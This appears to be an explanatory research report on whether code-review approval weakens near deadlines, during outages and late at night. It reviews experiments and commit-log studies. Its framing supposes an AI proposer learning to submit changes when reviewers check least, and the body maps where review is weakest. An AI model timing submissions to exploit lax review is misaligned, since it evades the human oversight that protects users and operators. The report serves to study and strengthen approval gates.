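# Deadlines, outages and off-hours as conditions for lax approval of changes, and whether an AI could learn to exploit them

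## How approval can weaken at certain times

An approval gate is a point in a procedure where a change cannot take effect until a person approves it. Software companies use one for changes to the code that runs their services. A drug regulator's decision on a new medicine and a finance office's decision on a large purchase work in much the same way. The person or AI system that submits the change is the proposer, and the person who checks it and approves or rejects it is the reviewer.

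People often worry that reviewers check changes less when a deadline is close, when a system is down, or late on a Friday. The worry has grown now that AI systems write and submit code changes themselves, because an AI that gains from approval and can choose when to submit might learn to pick those moments.

### One change, from submission to production

Software developers usually propose a change through a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before anyone merges it into the main code. Meta, the company behind Facebook, calls it a diff. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, lists the stages as branch, commit, open, review and merge.

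Suppose a developer at an online shop wants its servers to wait ten seconds, instead of three, before they give up on a card payment. She makes a branch, a separate copy of the code where her edits affect nobody, changes the number, and saves the edit as a commit. Then she opens a pull request, explaining that customers of slow banks need the extra seconds. Automated tests pass, and a colleague compares the old line with the new one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes approval, rejection and a request for revisions as the three outcomes of a review. The colleague requests a revision because, on a busy day, thousands of payments that each wait ten seconds could use up every connection the servers have. The developer adds a limit, he approves the new version, and she merges it.

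Customers keep the old version until someone deploys the change, meaning installs it in production (the live system). A company can add another gate at this step. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes how to require a named reviewer's approval before a deployment, and how to set a timer that delays it by anything from a minute to 30 days.

GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a project's administrators can block merges into the main branch until a change has a set number of approvals and passes chosen tests. They can also have GitHub cancel an approval if someone alters the change afterwards, so that a developer cannot get approval for one version and merge another. People cannot approve changes they propose themselves. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, someone who assigns a task to Copilot, GitHub's AI system, also cannot approve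 the pull request that Copilot opens for it. By default, though, administrators are exempt from the branch protection and can merge without approval. SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry standard for protecting software against tampering, has a stricter top level, which requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, although an organisation may exempt trusted bots.

### Pressured periods

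A pressured period is a deadline, outage, late night, weekend or holiday, when reviewers may check changes less. The clock, the calendar or the state of the system determines whether a period counts as pressured. Whether reviewers actually check less during these periods is the question to investigate.

Near a deadline, people want the change finished. *Emergencies*, a page in Google's code review guide, distinguishes hard deadlines, which would be disastrous to miss, from soft ones, when people would merely like to have a feature, and it classes most deadlines as soft. It also describes teams with release cycles of several weeks, where developers near the end of a cycle submit changes that "must get in" and reviewers give them only a superficial look. During an outage, the harm from delay grows by the minute, so even a careful reviewer has a reason to approve quickly.

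A reviewer may be tired late at night, but the hour has to be measured in the reviewer's local time. GitLab's *Change Management*, another code-hosting company's published rules for its own operations, uses Coordinated Universal Time for all scheduling, and 23:00 on that clock is mid-afternoon in San Francisco. A researcher who sorts approvals by the hour in a log, without knowing where the reviewers live, will misclassify some daytime approvals as night-time ones. On weekends and holidays, the problem is more that people are away. The company SwitchDin's copy of Google's guide lists situations that do not count as emergencies, including the end of a Friday and times when every reviewer is asleep in another time zone. Presumably developers had tried both as reasons for a quick approval.

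### Four ways a gate weakens

Approval weakens most simply when the reviewer spends less time on a change. The typical result is a comment of "LGTM", developers' shorthand for "looks good to me", on a change the reviewer hasn't examined closely. Kamalı and colleagues attribute this habit partly to reviewers who are too busy with other tasks but cannot decline the request.

Tiredness or unfamiliarity can also make a reviewer less able to judge the change, however long he looks at it. An engineer on a holiday shift, for example, may have to approve an edit to a database that an absent colleague built. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of review from developers' articles and forum threads, and treats depth (how much attention the reviewer gives) separately from the reviewer's skill. A tired reviewer could read every line of the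 payment change and still not think of the busy day.

Fewer reviewers may be available at these times. Isambard's *Emergency Changes*, a supercomputing team's procedure, tells staff to contact the chair or deputy of the board that approves changes. If they can't reach anyone on the board, they try the leadership team, and if that fails, they gather as many of the remaining colleagues as they think appropriate. That last group might not include anyone who knows the system being changed. A shortage of reviewers also leaves less time for each review, since those available have a longer queue.

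Approval can also be weaker without anyone being slack, because the rules themselves require less. An emergency change goes through a shorter approval procedure because the organisation expects delay to do more harm than error. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's summary of ITIL 4 (a widely used set of practices for running computer services), describes faster assessment and authorisation, with a full review after the change is in place. Under Google's version, the reviewer should care most about speed and whether the code really fixes the emergency, then review it more thoroughly later. Isambard's team keeps the usual questions but discusses them aloud in a meeting at short notice. A reviewer who approves in three minutes under such a rule has done what the organisation asked for. If a flaw gets through, the fault is in the rule or in the failure to carry out the later review.

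An outage at three on a Sunday morning can combine all four, but it is still useful to find out which one let the flaw through, because the remedy depends on the cause. Adding a second engineer to the night shift helps if reviewers are scarce, but does little if the procedure lets a change skip its tests.

Organisations can also control when changes are made. A change freeze is a set period in which an organisation blocks changes or requires higher approval for them. GitLab's *Deployment safety* gives the example of a planned vacation period when most employees are out. A cooling-off period is a minimum wait between a proposal or approval and when the change takes effect, and GitHub's deployment timer is one way to impose it. GitLab's stated reasons for freezes include the shortage of engineers to respond if something breaks, which would be a problem even if reviewers were as careful in holiday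 week as at any other time. The length of an outage after a Friday evening change is therefore a poor guide to how carefully anyone reviewed it, since a flaw may do more damage simply because nobody fixes it until Monday.

### Catch rate, and why approval figures mislead

The measure of an approval gate that matters here is its catch rate, the share of flawed changes that reviewers stop. A flawed change counts as stopped if a reviewer sends it back and the proposer repairs it, even if the repaired version is later approved. Hardly any organisation can work out its catch rate from its records, so people usually measure how often and how fast reviewers approve changes instead.

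Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Each row below has 100 changes, and for simplicity the reviewers never stop a sound one.

| Period | Flawed changes | Flawed changes stopped | Approval rate | Catch rate | Flawed changes let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday afternoon | 20 | 15 | 85% | 75% | 5 |
| Friday evening, easier changes, same checking | 4 | 3 | 97% | 75% | 1 |
| Friday evening, same changes, weaker checking | 20 | 5 | 95% | 25% | 15 |
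| Friday evening, easier changes, weaker checking | 8 | 2 | 98% | 25% | 6 |

All three Friday evenings have a higher approval rate than the Tuesday. On one of them, the reviewers are as good as on Tuesday but approve more because fewer of the changes are flawed. They approve 97% of changes, while the weak reviewers in the row below approve 95% and let fifteen flaws through.

If a share *f* of changes is flawed, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the flawed changes and stop no others, the approval rate is 1 − *fc*. The approval rate gives only the product of *f* and *c*, so a high rate can mean that reviewers check poorly or that few changes are flawed.

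Counting failures after release does not solve the problem, as the last row shows. On that Friday, 6 of the 98 approved changes carry a flaw, and on the Tuesday, 5 of 85 do. Both rates are about 6%, so an analyst who looked only at failures would see no difference between the two gates, although one catches three flaws in four and the other only one in four. The analyst could calculate the catch rate by dividing the number of flaws stopped by the total number stopped and let through. But that requires full counts of both, and reviewers also reject changes for reasons other than flaws, while many flaws stay hidden for a long time, as the payment change's missing limit would have until the first big sale.

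Speed has the same weakness. A reviewer who approves a 10-line change in 5 minutes has spent 30 seconds on each line, while one who takes 40 minutes over 200 lines has spent 12. Urgent changes are often short (Google's definition of an emergency change requires it to be small), and the reviewer may already know those lines well after working on the same outage all evening. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the amount of review a team completes can rise because reviewers have more experience, because they read less closely, or because automated review has replaced human reading. The logged time from opening to approval also includes time when the pull request was waiting in a queue or still unfinished.

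### The selection effect

Most of these difficulties come from selection effects, which are misleading patterns that arise because different changes, people or cases appear at different times. For example, GitLab has a partial freeze every weekend, from 01:00 on Saturday to 21:00 on Sunday UTC. Except in emergencies, it blocks the two riskier of the company's four classes of infrastructure change. Suppose an analyst found that GitLab's weekend infrastructure changes were approved faster and broke less than its weekday ones. That could easily be true even if weekend reviewers were paying little attention, because the freeze had already held back most of the dangerous changes.

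The bias can also go in the opposite direction. When an office must decide by a fixed date, staff may settle the easy cases early, so the cases still open on the last day are the hard ones. More errors among last-day decisions would then be partly due to harder cases. Judging the direction of the bias requires knowledge of the particular office.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Experiments deal with the selection effect best. A researcher can plant known flaws in a set of changes, randomly assign some reviewers a time limit, and count the flaws each group finds. The researcher can then calculate each group's catch rate and attribute the difference to the time limit. But a study differs from a Friday evening at work, because participants know they are being observed and no customer loses money if they miss a flaw.

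Software records, by contrast, contain very large numbers of real approvals, each with a time, but they show little about how reviewers reached their decisions. Manji (2026) points out in *Who Approved This?* that a GitHub approval records an account, a revision, a state and a time. At Manji's own company, AI agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, and nobody could tell from GitHub's records whether the lead or an agent had made the decision. An engineer there approved two changes on a condition, but GitHub stored two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged with the condition unmet. A lack of comments is also hard to interpret, since reviewers may inspect a change and leave no trace, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cautions.

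How researchers classify log entries can reverse the direction of a trend. Agarwal and colleagues compared pull requests by AI agents with those by people, and whether the agents' work appeared more or less independently reviewed depended on whether the developer who had started the agent counted as a reviewer or as the author. Researchers who study timing face similar choices at every step. They can compare changes of similar size that went to the same reviewer, which removes some of the selection effect, but they cannot match changes on anything missing from the log, such as urgency.

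Records from other approval offices, such as drug regulators and patent offices, can help show whether deadlines weaken review when a law or a budget year sets the deadline, because neither the proposer nor the reviewer chose it. For some of these decisions, safety warnings or court cases in later years also give researchers some measure of error. How far the results apply to software is a matter of judgement, because an official who spends months on a file is doing a rather different job from an engineer who has twenty minutes to review a page of code.

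Reports of single incidents are the most detailed. A good one can trace a flawed change past each person who might have stopped it, showing that a particular weakness exists and can cause harm. Such reports cannot show how common the weakness is, because people seldom write reports about hurried approvals that turn out fine. Their writers also know the outcome, which makes a tired reviewer or a late hour look more like the cause than it would have at the time.

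## Experiments on checking work under time pressure

### Speed and accuracy

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on hurried software work, mentions that scientists have observed it even in ants and bumblebees. For reviewers, much of the trade-off arises because they find the obvious flaws in the first few minutes and the rest take longer, so each extra minute of reading turns up fewer new flaws.

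A hypothetical reviewer finds a share 1 − e^(−*t*/20) of a change's flaws in *t* minutes, which is 63% in 20 minutes and 39% in 10. If the change has ten flaws, she finds about six in 20 minutes, a rate of 19 an hour, or about four in 10 minutes, a rate of 24 an hour. Researchers call the total found effectiveness and the number found per hour efficiency. Stopping this reviewer after 10 minutes therefore lowers her effectiveness and raises her efficiency, even though she reads as well in each of those minutes as she would with the full 20.

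An approval gate depends on effectiveness, the share of flaws reviewers catch, regardless of how many hours they save. A missed flaw does the same damage however quickly the reviewer found the others.

Pressure might also change how well a reviewer uses each minute. According to the Yerkes-Dodson law, which dates from the early twentieth century, performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls. A mild deadline could therefore make a bored reviewer more attentive, while a severe one could make her overlook things she would normally see. Requiring a minimum reading time helps reviewers who stop too soon, but it may do little for those who are too stressed to read properly.

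### Looking for defects in a hurry

Kuutila and colleagues went through 5,414 sources and kept 102 papers. In most of the high-quality studies among them, people under time pressure were more productive but did lower-quality work. Among the papers that had measured outcomes and statistical tests, they counted nine in which pressure reduced quality and three in which quality rose. Efficiency improved in seven papers and declined in two, and in another two moderate pressure helped but heavy pressure hurt.

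The nine papers are weaker evidence about reviewers than the count suggests. Kuutila and colleagues counted each result by its direction, whatever its strength, and in two of the nine, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more than a third of the time. The company studies also tended to measure quality by product defects or customer satisfaction, neither of which separates weaker checking from worse code. But Kuutila and colleagues also cite a survey of 226 people in which 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to software reviews, making it the most common one.

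In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues tested checking directly. They gave 54 software engineering students in Finland a specification, a written description of what a program should do. The students had to design test cases from it and list its defects, such as a missing rule for credit card withdrawals. Most of them did this twice, once under time pressure and once without, using a specification for a cash machine in the first session and one for a web shop in the second. To create time pressure without a fixed limit, the researchers multiplied students' marks by a number that fell with every minute used, from 1.8 at 5 minutes to 1.0 at 45 and 0.2 at 85.

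| Average per student | With pressure | Without pressure | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 | −0.19 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 | 0.65 |
| Test-case score | 23.61 | 23.50 | 0.02 |
| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 | 1.28 |

Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

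The hurried students found about 9% fewer defects, a gap that could easily be chance, and their test cases were no worse. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that managers could use moderate pressure for short periods on well-structured tasks. This is the best evidence here that hurrying people can do little harm to the quality of their work, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on defects found runs from −0.59 to 0.20, which is compatible with anything from a medium-sized loss to a small gain.

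Mäntylä and colleagues suspect that there was a real loss, and that it arose only because the students spent less time. Across both conditions, students who took longer found more defects (a correlation of 0.43). If so, the hurried students were like the invented reviewer, who reads as well as ever but stops too soon. The researchers also counted all defects equally, so finding a trivial defect made up for missing the most dangerous one, which it would not do at an approval gate.

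*More testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013) reports an experiment in which 130 students tested a program by hand. Those with restricted time found fewer defects, though more per hour. The difference was far too large to put down to chance, but Mäntylä and colleagues later listed unequal settings between the two groups as a weakness of the experiment.

Mäntylä and Itkonen also calculated that several hurried testers could find 71% more defects than unhurried ones for the same total effort, presumably because different people notice different things, though someone then has to sort out the duplicate reports. This suggests that during an outage, two colleagues who separately read a fix for ten minutes might do at least as well as one who reads it for twenty, and customers would wait half as long. However, a second reviewer is often hard to find during an outage.

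Professional auditors, who check other people's accounts, are closer to code reviewers than students are. Mäntylä and colleagues cite an experiment by McDaniel with 179 auditors, in which time pressure raised efficiency and lowered effectiveness. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which auditors' performance under time pressure fell more on the more complex of two tasks.

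Experience may offer some protection. According to the same review, experienced auditors make fewer errors under time pressure. In the specification experiment, students who had worked in the software industry found slightly more defects under pressure (4.8 against 4.2), while students without that experience found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). This difference between the groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.08), and Mäntylä and colleagues tried several measures of knowledge, so it is only weak evidence.

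Time pressure can also change what people look at. Kuutila and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Fehrenbacher and Smith in which 106 students decided which software to acquire. Under time pressure, students concentrated on broad topics and spent less effort on details, felt less confident, and were keener to postpone the decision. Students who were under time pressure and also had to write down the reasons for their choice searched the information best. Writing down a reason takes a reviewer a minute or two, so requiring one may be a practical safeguard for hurried approvals, although choosing a product is a different task from finding a flaw.

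### A night without sleep

Experiments with time limits are little help in judging late-night reviewers, who may have plenty of time but be very tired. The closest controlled evidence comes from *Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018), which studied 45 final-year computer science students at an Italian university. Twenty-three agreed to stay awake all night, and 22 slept as usual. At nine the next morning, they all had 90 minutes to write a program that turns English into Pig Latin, a word game that moves the first consonants of a word to its end.

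The rested students' programs passed 29% of the researchers' test conditions on average, and the sleepless students' programs passed 14%. The second figure excludes eight of the 23 sleepless students because their results on a reaction test cast doubt on whether they had stayed awake. Including them raises the average only to 15%.

A bigger weakness is that the students chose their own group, which is why the researchers call the study a quasi-experiment. Those willing to give up a night's sleep before a programming task may have differed from the others in motivation or habits, even though the two groups had similar grades.

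The sleepless students had been awake for nearly 21 hours on average, so they were also more tired than most people who approve a change late in the evening. Someone who gets up at seven has been awake for 16 hours at eleven at night and would not reach the students' average until about a quarter to four the next morning. The experiment is therefore more informative about an engineer who has been up all night with a failing system than about one who is working a bit late. For milder tiredness, Fucci and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 31,000 users of Microsoft products, in which a night of less than six hours' sleep slowed reactions by up to 4%. That effect is far smaller, but it is on speed rather than judgement.

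The student experiment and the records of late-night commits both concern writing code, so it is uncertain whether reviewing suffers as much. The sleepless students made more edits to fix syntax errors, which Fucci and colleagues attributed to inattention. A programmer who makes a syntax error gets an error message, but a reviewer who skips a line gets no warning, so inattention could well do more harm in review than in writing.

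### Checking an AI's answer against the clock

When an AI system proposes a change, the reviewer starts with a finished answer that usually looks plausible. Time pressure might then affect how readily reviewers defer to that answer, as well as how many problems they find. The tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking is called automation bias.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. The AI was a real system, very accurate on about half the images and error-prone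 on the rest.

When participants worked alone, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. When they saw the AI's estimate, the errors fell to 11.7 and 12.2 points, so the AI made them more accurate and seemed to reduce the effect of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues also measured reliance on the AI by how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, with 0 for ignoring it and 1 for adopting it. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw 40% from the AI and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Participants relied on the AI more under the countdown, with the average score rising from 0.49 to 0.55.

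Relying more on the AI is sensible when the AI is right. To count the harm when it is wrong, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which a sample needs for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been on the correct side of the threshold when working alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and nineteen without, but the average error in them was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

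The equal counts are weak evidence that time pressure does no harm, since nineteen cases on each side could reveal only a large difference. The 7% also understates how persuasive a wrong AI answer is, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had already been wrong alone. The relevant figure for an approval gate is the share of wrong AI answers that misled someone who would otherwise have judged correctly, which must be higher.

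*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiment and estimated that the AI's number influenced the final answer nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate did, and that the AI's influence grew under the countdown. People with more professional experience relied on it less. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another analysis of pathologists who worked with AI, found that under time pressure, how far people followed the AI depended less on how close its number was to their own. An answer far from what an expert expected is normally a reason to look again. If hurry weakens that reaction in code review too, a strange change is more likely to be approved.

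*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found that the timing of AI advice matters. Participants prescribed medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. Some saw an AI's recommendation before deciding, others saw it only after giving their own answer, and others had no help or a mixture. Under time pressure, participants saw one timer for the whole session and another that pushed them to finish each puzzle.

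In Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment, with 316 people and a single 20-minute session, those under time pressure followed wrong recommendations more when they saw them first than under the other arrangements. People without timers showed no such difference. Code reviewers are almost always in the more vulnerable position, because the proposer's solution is what they are reviewing. A team could counter this by asking reviewers to write down what the change should do, and what could go wrong, before they open the code.

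In the smaller experiment, 159 people solved puzzles in four five-minute blocks, with the timers on in some blocks and off in others. Once people had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same after the timers were gone. Twenty minutes of puzzles is weak evidence about working habits, but the result raises the possibility that hurried reviewing continues for a while after a deadline has passed.

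Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rice and others in which reliance rose and one by Rieger and Manzey in which it fell. In some tasks a hurried person can save time by ignoring the machine and deciding alone, but a reviewer cannot, so there is reason to give more weight to the experiments in which reliance rose.

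### What gets through without a deadline

To estimate how much time pressure harms checking, we need to know how well people check without it, and they do not check AI-written code very well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and the researchers put them under no special time pressure.

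They left 43 of 71 silent defects (61%) unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 cases it was only a general step, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code was meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example would not expose this defect, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, though in five of these they did not recognize what it showed.

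Participants recognised 30 defects in this way and repaired 26 of them, and they repaired two more by other means. A reviewer at an approval gate only has to recognise a flaw and send the change back, so the equivalent catch rate counts all 32 of these defects out of 71, or about 45%. The share of defects resolved ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, and was 17% for the six beginners and 57% for the seven advanced programmers.

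Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Finding the defect may explain the extra time, since someone who finds a defect then has to spend time fixing it. Only an experiment that sets how long participants have could show whether more time leads to more catches.

Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing which of their solutions had failed. They made extra checks about as often as before but chose better ones, though some of the gain could come from practice. Their alertness may also have been brief. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, although only six people faced that sequence.

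Before the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom said that they checked less when they were rushed. One added that they might not even notice doing this when really busy. If that is typical, asking reviewers whether they were careful when rushed will not reveal much.

### Reminders that speed up review

Microsoft and Meta have each run large trials of automatic reminders for slow code reviews. A reminder is a mild form of pressure, and the trials are valuable because they involved professionals doing their real work.

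*Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool built at Microsoft that predicts how long a pull request should take and, if it is overdue, reminds whoever is holding it up. The researchers tested it for nine months in 147 repositories (where teams keep their code). They randomly chose 8,500 of 12,356 overdue pull requests to receive a reminder. These stayed open about 60% less time on average than the overdue ones without a reminder, and developers rated 73% of the reminders positively.

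The tool was designed to speed up pull requests, avoid needless notifications and work across thousands of repositories, not to maintain the catch rate. The headline results cover time and developers' opinions, so they don't show whether reminded reviewers let more flaws through or read faster. Maddila and colleagues explain that people lose track of pull requests when they follow several projects, and some of the reminders went to the proposer. If a pull request sits forgotten for four days and then gets a careful half-hour review on the fifth, a reminder would get it finished much sooner, and the review could be just as careful.

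Meta's researchers considered the danger of careless approval. *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, DX's newsletter summary of their paper, describes a 28-day trial with about 15,000 developers in the test group and 16,000 in the control group. A program called NudgeBot reminded reviewers about diffs that nobody had acted on for 24 hours. The average time that diffs spent waiting for review fell by 6.8%, and the share that took more than three days to close fell by 12%.

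The researchers also recorded how long reviewers spent looking at each diff, to detect rubber-stamping, meaning approval without a real review. They found no statistically significant decline. This is better than assuming that quality held up, but it is indirect evidence. DX gives no range for the possible change, so readers can't tell whether there was no decline or the trial was unable to detect one. Viewing time is also an imperfect substitute for the catch rate, since people in the experiment with silent defects often did extra checks and still missed the flaw. Counting the flaws that later surfaced in approved diffs would have been a more direct test, though such counts are delayed and incomplete.

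The trials show that a company can substantially cut the time a change spends in review without obviously making reviewers read less. Much of that time was probably spent waiting. During an outage or an hour before a release, there may be no waiting left to remove, in which case reviewers can only go faster by reading less.

### How far this applies to a production change

People who spend less time looking for flaws find fewer of them. Of the experimental results, this one applies best to professional reviewers, because it holds for professional auditors as well as students and follows from the nature of searching. The size of the effect does not carry over from the experiments, because it depends on how thorough the reviewer normally is. Being rushed on a Friday evening would make little difference to someone who always approves changes after a glance, but it could make a careful reviewer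 of complicated code miss many more flaws.

The finding that people rely more on AI under time pressure probably holds for code review too. The pathologists were experts doing a task from their own job, so the usual objection to student volunteers does not apply. But judging an image in ten seconds is very different from reviewing a page of code for twenty minutes. Rosbach and colleagues add that real deadlines in pathology involve a workload of many samples rather than a time limit on each one. A reviewer with nine pull requests waiting is in the same position and can choose which ones to hurry.

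The consequences also differed, because nobody in the laboratory experiments could take down a payment system by missing a flaw. An engineer who will have to repair the damage at two in the morning has a strong reason to read carefully, but also a strong reason to read fast during an outage. We can't tell from the experiments which reason has more influence.

Reviewers can also turn a change down for now, an option most of the participants lacked. The pathologists had to give a number, and the alien doctors had to prescribe something. Fehrenbacher and Smith's hurried students were keener to postpone their decision, so real reviewers under pressure might reject or delay more changes, and the catch rate could then hold steady or even rise. This seems more likely on a quiet Friday evening, when a change can wait until Monday, than an hour before a fixed release.

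None of these experiments varied the time of day when working approvers made their decisions, or put them through a simulated outage. A suitable experiment would ask engineers who approve production changes to review a set of realistic changes, some sound and some with known flaws. Without the sound changes, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Each session would be randomly assigned to the afternoon or the late evening in the engineer's local time, and separately to a generous or a short time limit, to distinguish the effect of tiredness from that of haste. To simulate an outage, some sessions could add alarms and a manager asking for news every few minutes.

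Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose reviewers catch 45% of flaws in the afternoon and 35% late at night. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level, the researchers would need reviews of roughly 370 flawed changes at each time of day, and more if each engineer reviewed several. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 in total. A company as large as Meta could get enough reviews from its own staff, but it would have to withdraw every planted flaw before anyone could deploy it.

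## Software records by hour, weekday and release date

Open-source projects publish the changes they accept, usually with the time the author saved each one. Researchers use these records to check whether changes saved at certain hours or on certain days have more bugs. They first have to work out which changes had bugs because, unlike in an experiment, nobody planted them.

### Tracing a bug to its source

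Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, described a way to find the commit that probably introduced a bug, which later studies adopted. A researcher finds a commit that fixed a bug, lists the lines it changed or deleted, and looks up which earlier commit last touched each line. If the earlier commit predates the bug report, the researcher counts it as a probable source of the bug.

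In one example, a user reported bug 42233 on 3 April 2003, and a developer later fixed it by changing lines 20, 40 and 60 of a file. Line 40 dated from May and line 60 from June, so neither could have caused a bug reported in April. That leaves line 20, from February, which divided a number by zero. The bug rate for an hour or a weekday is the share of its commits that later fixes trace back to in this way.

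*Don't Program on Fridays!* (2005), a companion paper by the same researchers, notes that the traced commit often, but not always, introduced the bug. A developer fixing a bug may also tidy a harmless line nearby, or the code may have been correct until the requirements changed. The method also misses many bugs because it needs a link between the fix and a bug report. Śliwerski and colleagues could link only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse, a tool for programmers, and 55% of those in Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser.

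Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, in *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, applied the method to the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and the Xorg display server. Only 2.3% of the Linux bug fixes had a link to a bug report, so the researchers searched commit messages for the word "fix". This finds more fixes, but without a report date they could not rule out commits made after the bug appeared. When a fix only added new lines, they blamed whoever wrote the line just above, though that line may have had nothing to do with the bug.

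They checked the keyword search by reading 200 random commits from each project. Its precision, the share of flagged commits that really were fixes, was 87% for Linux, 86% for PostgreSQL and 75% for Xorg. Its recall, the share of real fixes it found, was 73%, 71% and 64% respectively. These estimates are rough. Only 40 of the sampled Xorg commits contained the keyword, so the true precision there could plausibly be anything from 60% to 86%.

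More importantly, the figures cover only the first step. Eyolfson and colleagues looked at some of the tracing results and noticed nothing odd, but they did not systematically check how often the tracing led to the right commit. The accuracy of the final bug rates is therefore unknown.

Mistakes that are equally common at all hours would mostly make the differences between hours look smaller, but clustered mistakes are a more serious problem. In one group of 33 Xorg commits, the bug rate first came out at about 60%. The researchers found that a developer had made large improvements to the code that resizes and rotates the screen. The keyword search had mistaken later commits to the same code for bug fixes because they mentioned "fixed-point" arithmetic or a file called xfixes.c. Twelve of the 33 commits had been wrongly blamed for bugs, and correcting this lowered the rate to 24%. That group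 came from an analysis of developers' experience, but if one developer did a similar project at night, it could distort the night-time rate in the same way.

### Fridays and other weekdays

Śliwerski and colleagues found that the bug rate was highest on Fridays in both their projects. The table gives the rate as a percentage of revisions, which are changes to single files.

| Day | Eclipse | Mozilla |
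|---|---|---|
| Monday | 11.3 | 39.1 |
| Tuesday | 10.4 | 44.1 |
| Wednesday | 11.1 | 41.2 |
| Thursday | 12.1 | 40.8 |
| Friday | 12.2 | 46.2 |
| Saturday | 11.7 | 44.9 |
| Sunday | 11.6 | 26.4 |
| Average | 11.4 | 41.5 |

In Eclipse, Friday's rate was only 0.8 points above the average and almost the same as Thursday's. Śliwerski and colleagues reported no test of whether chance could explain the differences. Chance may matter more than the size of the archives suggests, because a developer who changes 300 files at once adds 300 revisions to that day's figures. Eclipse commits that led to later fixes touched 7.5 files on average, with a standard deviation of 44, so some must have been very large, and a few of those on Fridays could raise the Friday rate.

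Part of the Eclipse result is also a selection effect. In that project, 23.7% of bug fixes needed a further fix later, compared with 8.1% of other changes. Bug fixes made up 24.0% of revisions on Fridays, instead of the usual 20.8%. Even if Friday's fixes and Friday's other changes had each been as risky as on an average day, the larger share of fixes would have raised the Friday rate by about half a point, which is more than half of the difference.

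The same explanation fails for Mozilla, where the share of fixes on Fridays was normal. Ordinary changes made there on Fridays needed a later fix slightly less often than average (37.3% against 38.1%), but 55.6% of Friday's fixes needed another fix, compared with 45.2% on average. People may have hurried to fix bugs before the weekend, or they may have left hard bugs until the end of the week, in which case more fixes would have gone wrong however carefully they worked.

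Eyolfson and colleagues did not find Friday significantly worse than average in any of their three projects. Linux had its lowest bug rate on Sunday and its highest on Monday, PostgreSQL had a noticeable rise on Sunday, and no day stood out in Xorg. They concluded that predicting bugs from the weekday requires working out the pattern for each project separately. The results from all five projects give little support for a general rule that Friday changes are worse.

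### After midnight

The hour of the day made a more consistent difference. Eyolfson and colleagues converted commit times to each developer's local time and found the same pattern in all three projects.

| Project | Commits | Bug rate, all hours | Midnight to 4 AM | 8 AM to noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 263,780 | 25.6% | 29.4% | 22.6% |
| PostgreSQL | 32,499 | 24.3% | 26.5% | 19.8% |
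| Xorg server | 10,835 | 20.3% | 24.1% | 18.0% |

In each project, the rate is six or seven points higher after midnight than in the morning. The researchers chose these four-hour blocks after seeing the hourly results, which makes a chance pattern easier to find, but the differences remained significant after a correction for this. However, their test treats every commit as independent, so a developer who saves ten related commits in one bad night counts ten times. This makes the evidence somewhat weaker than the very small *p*-values imply.

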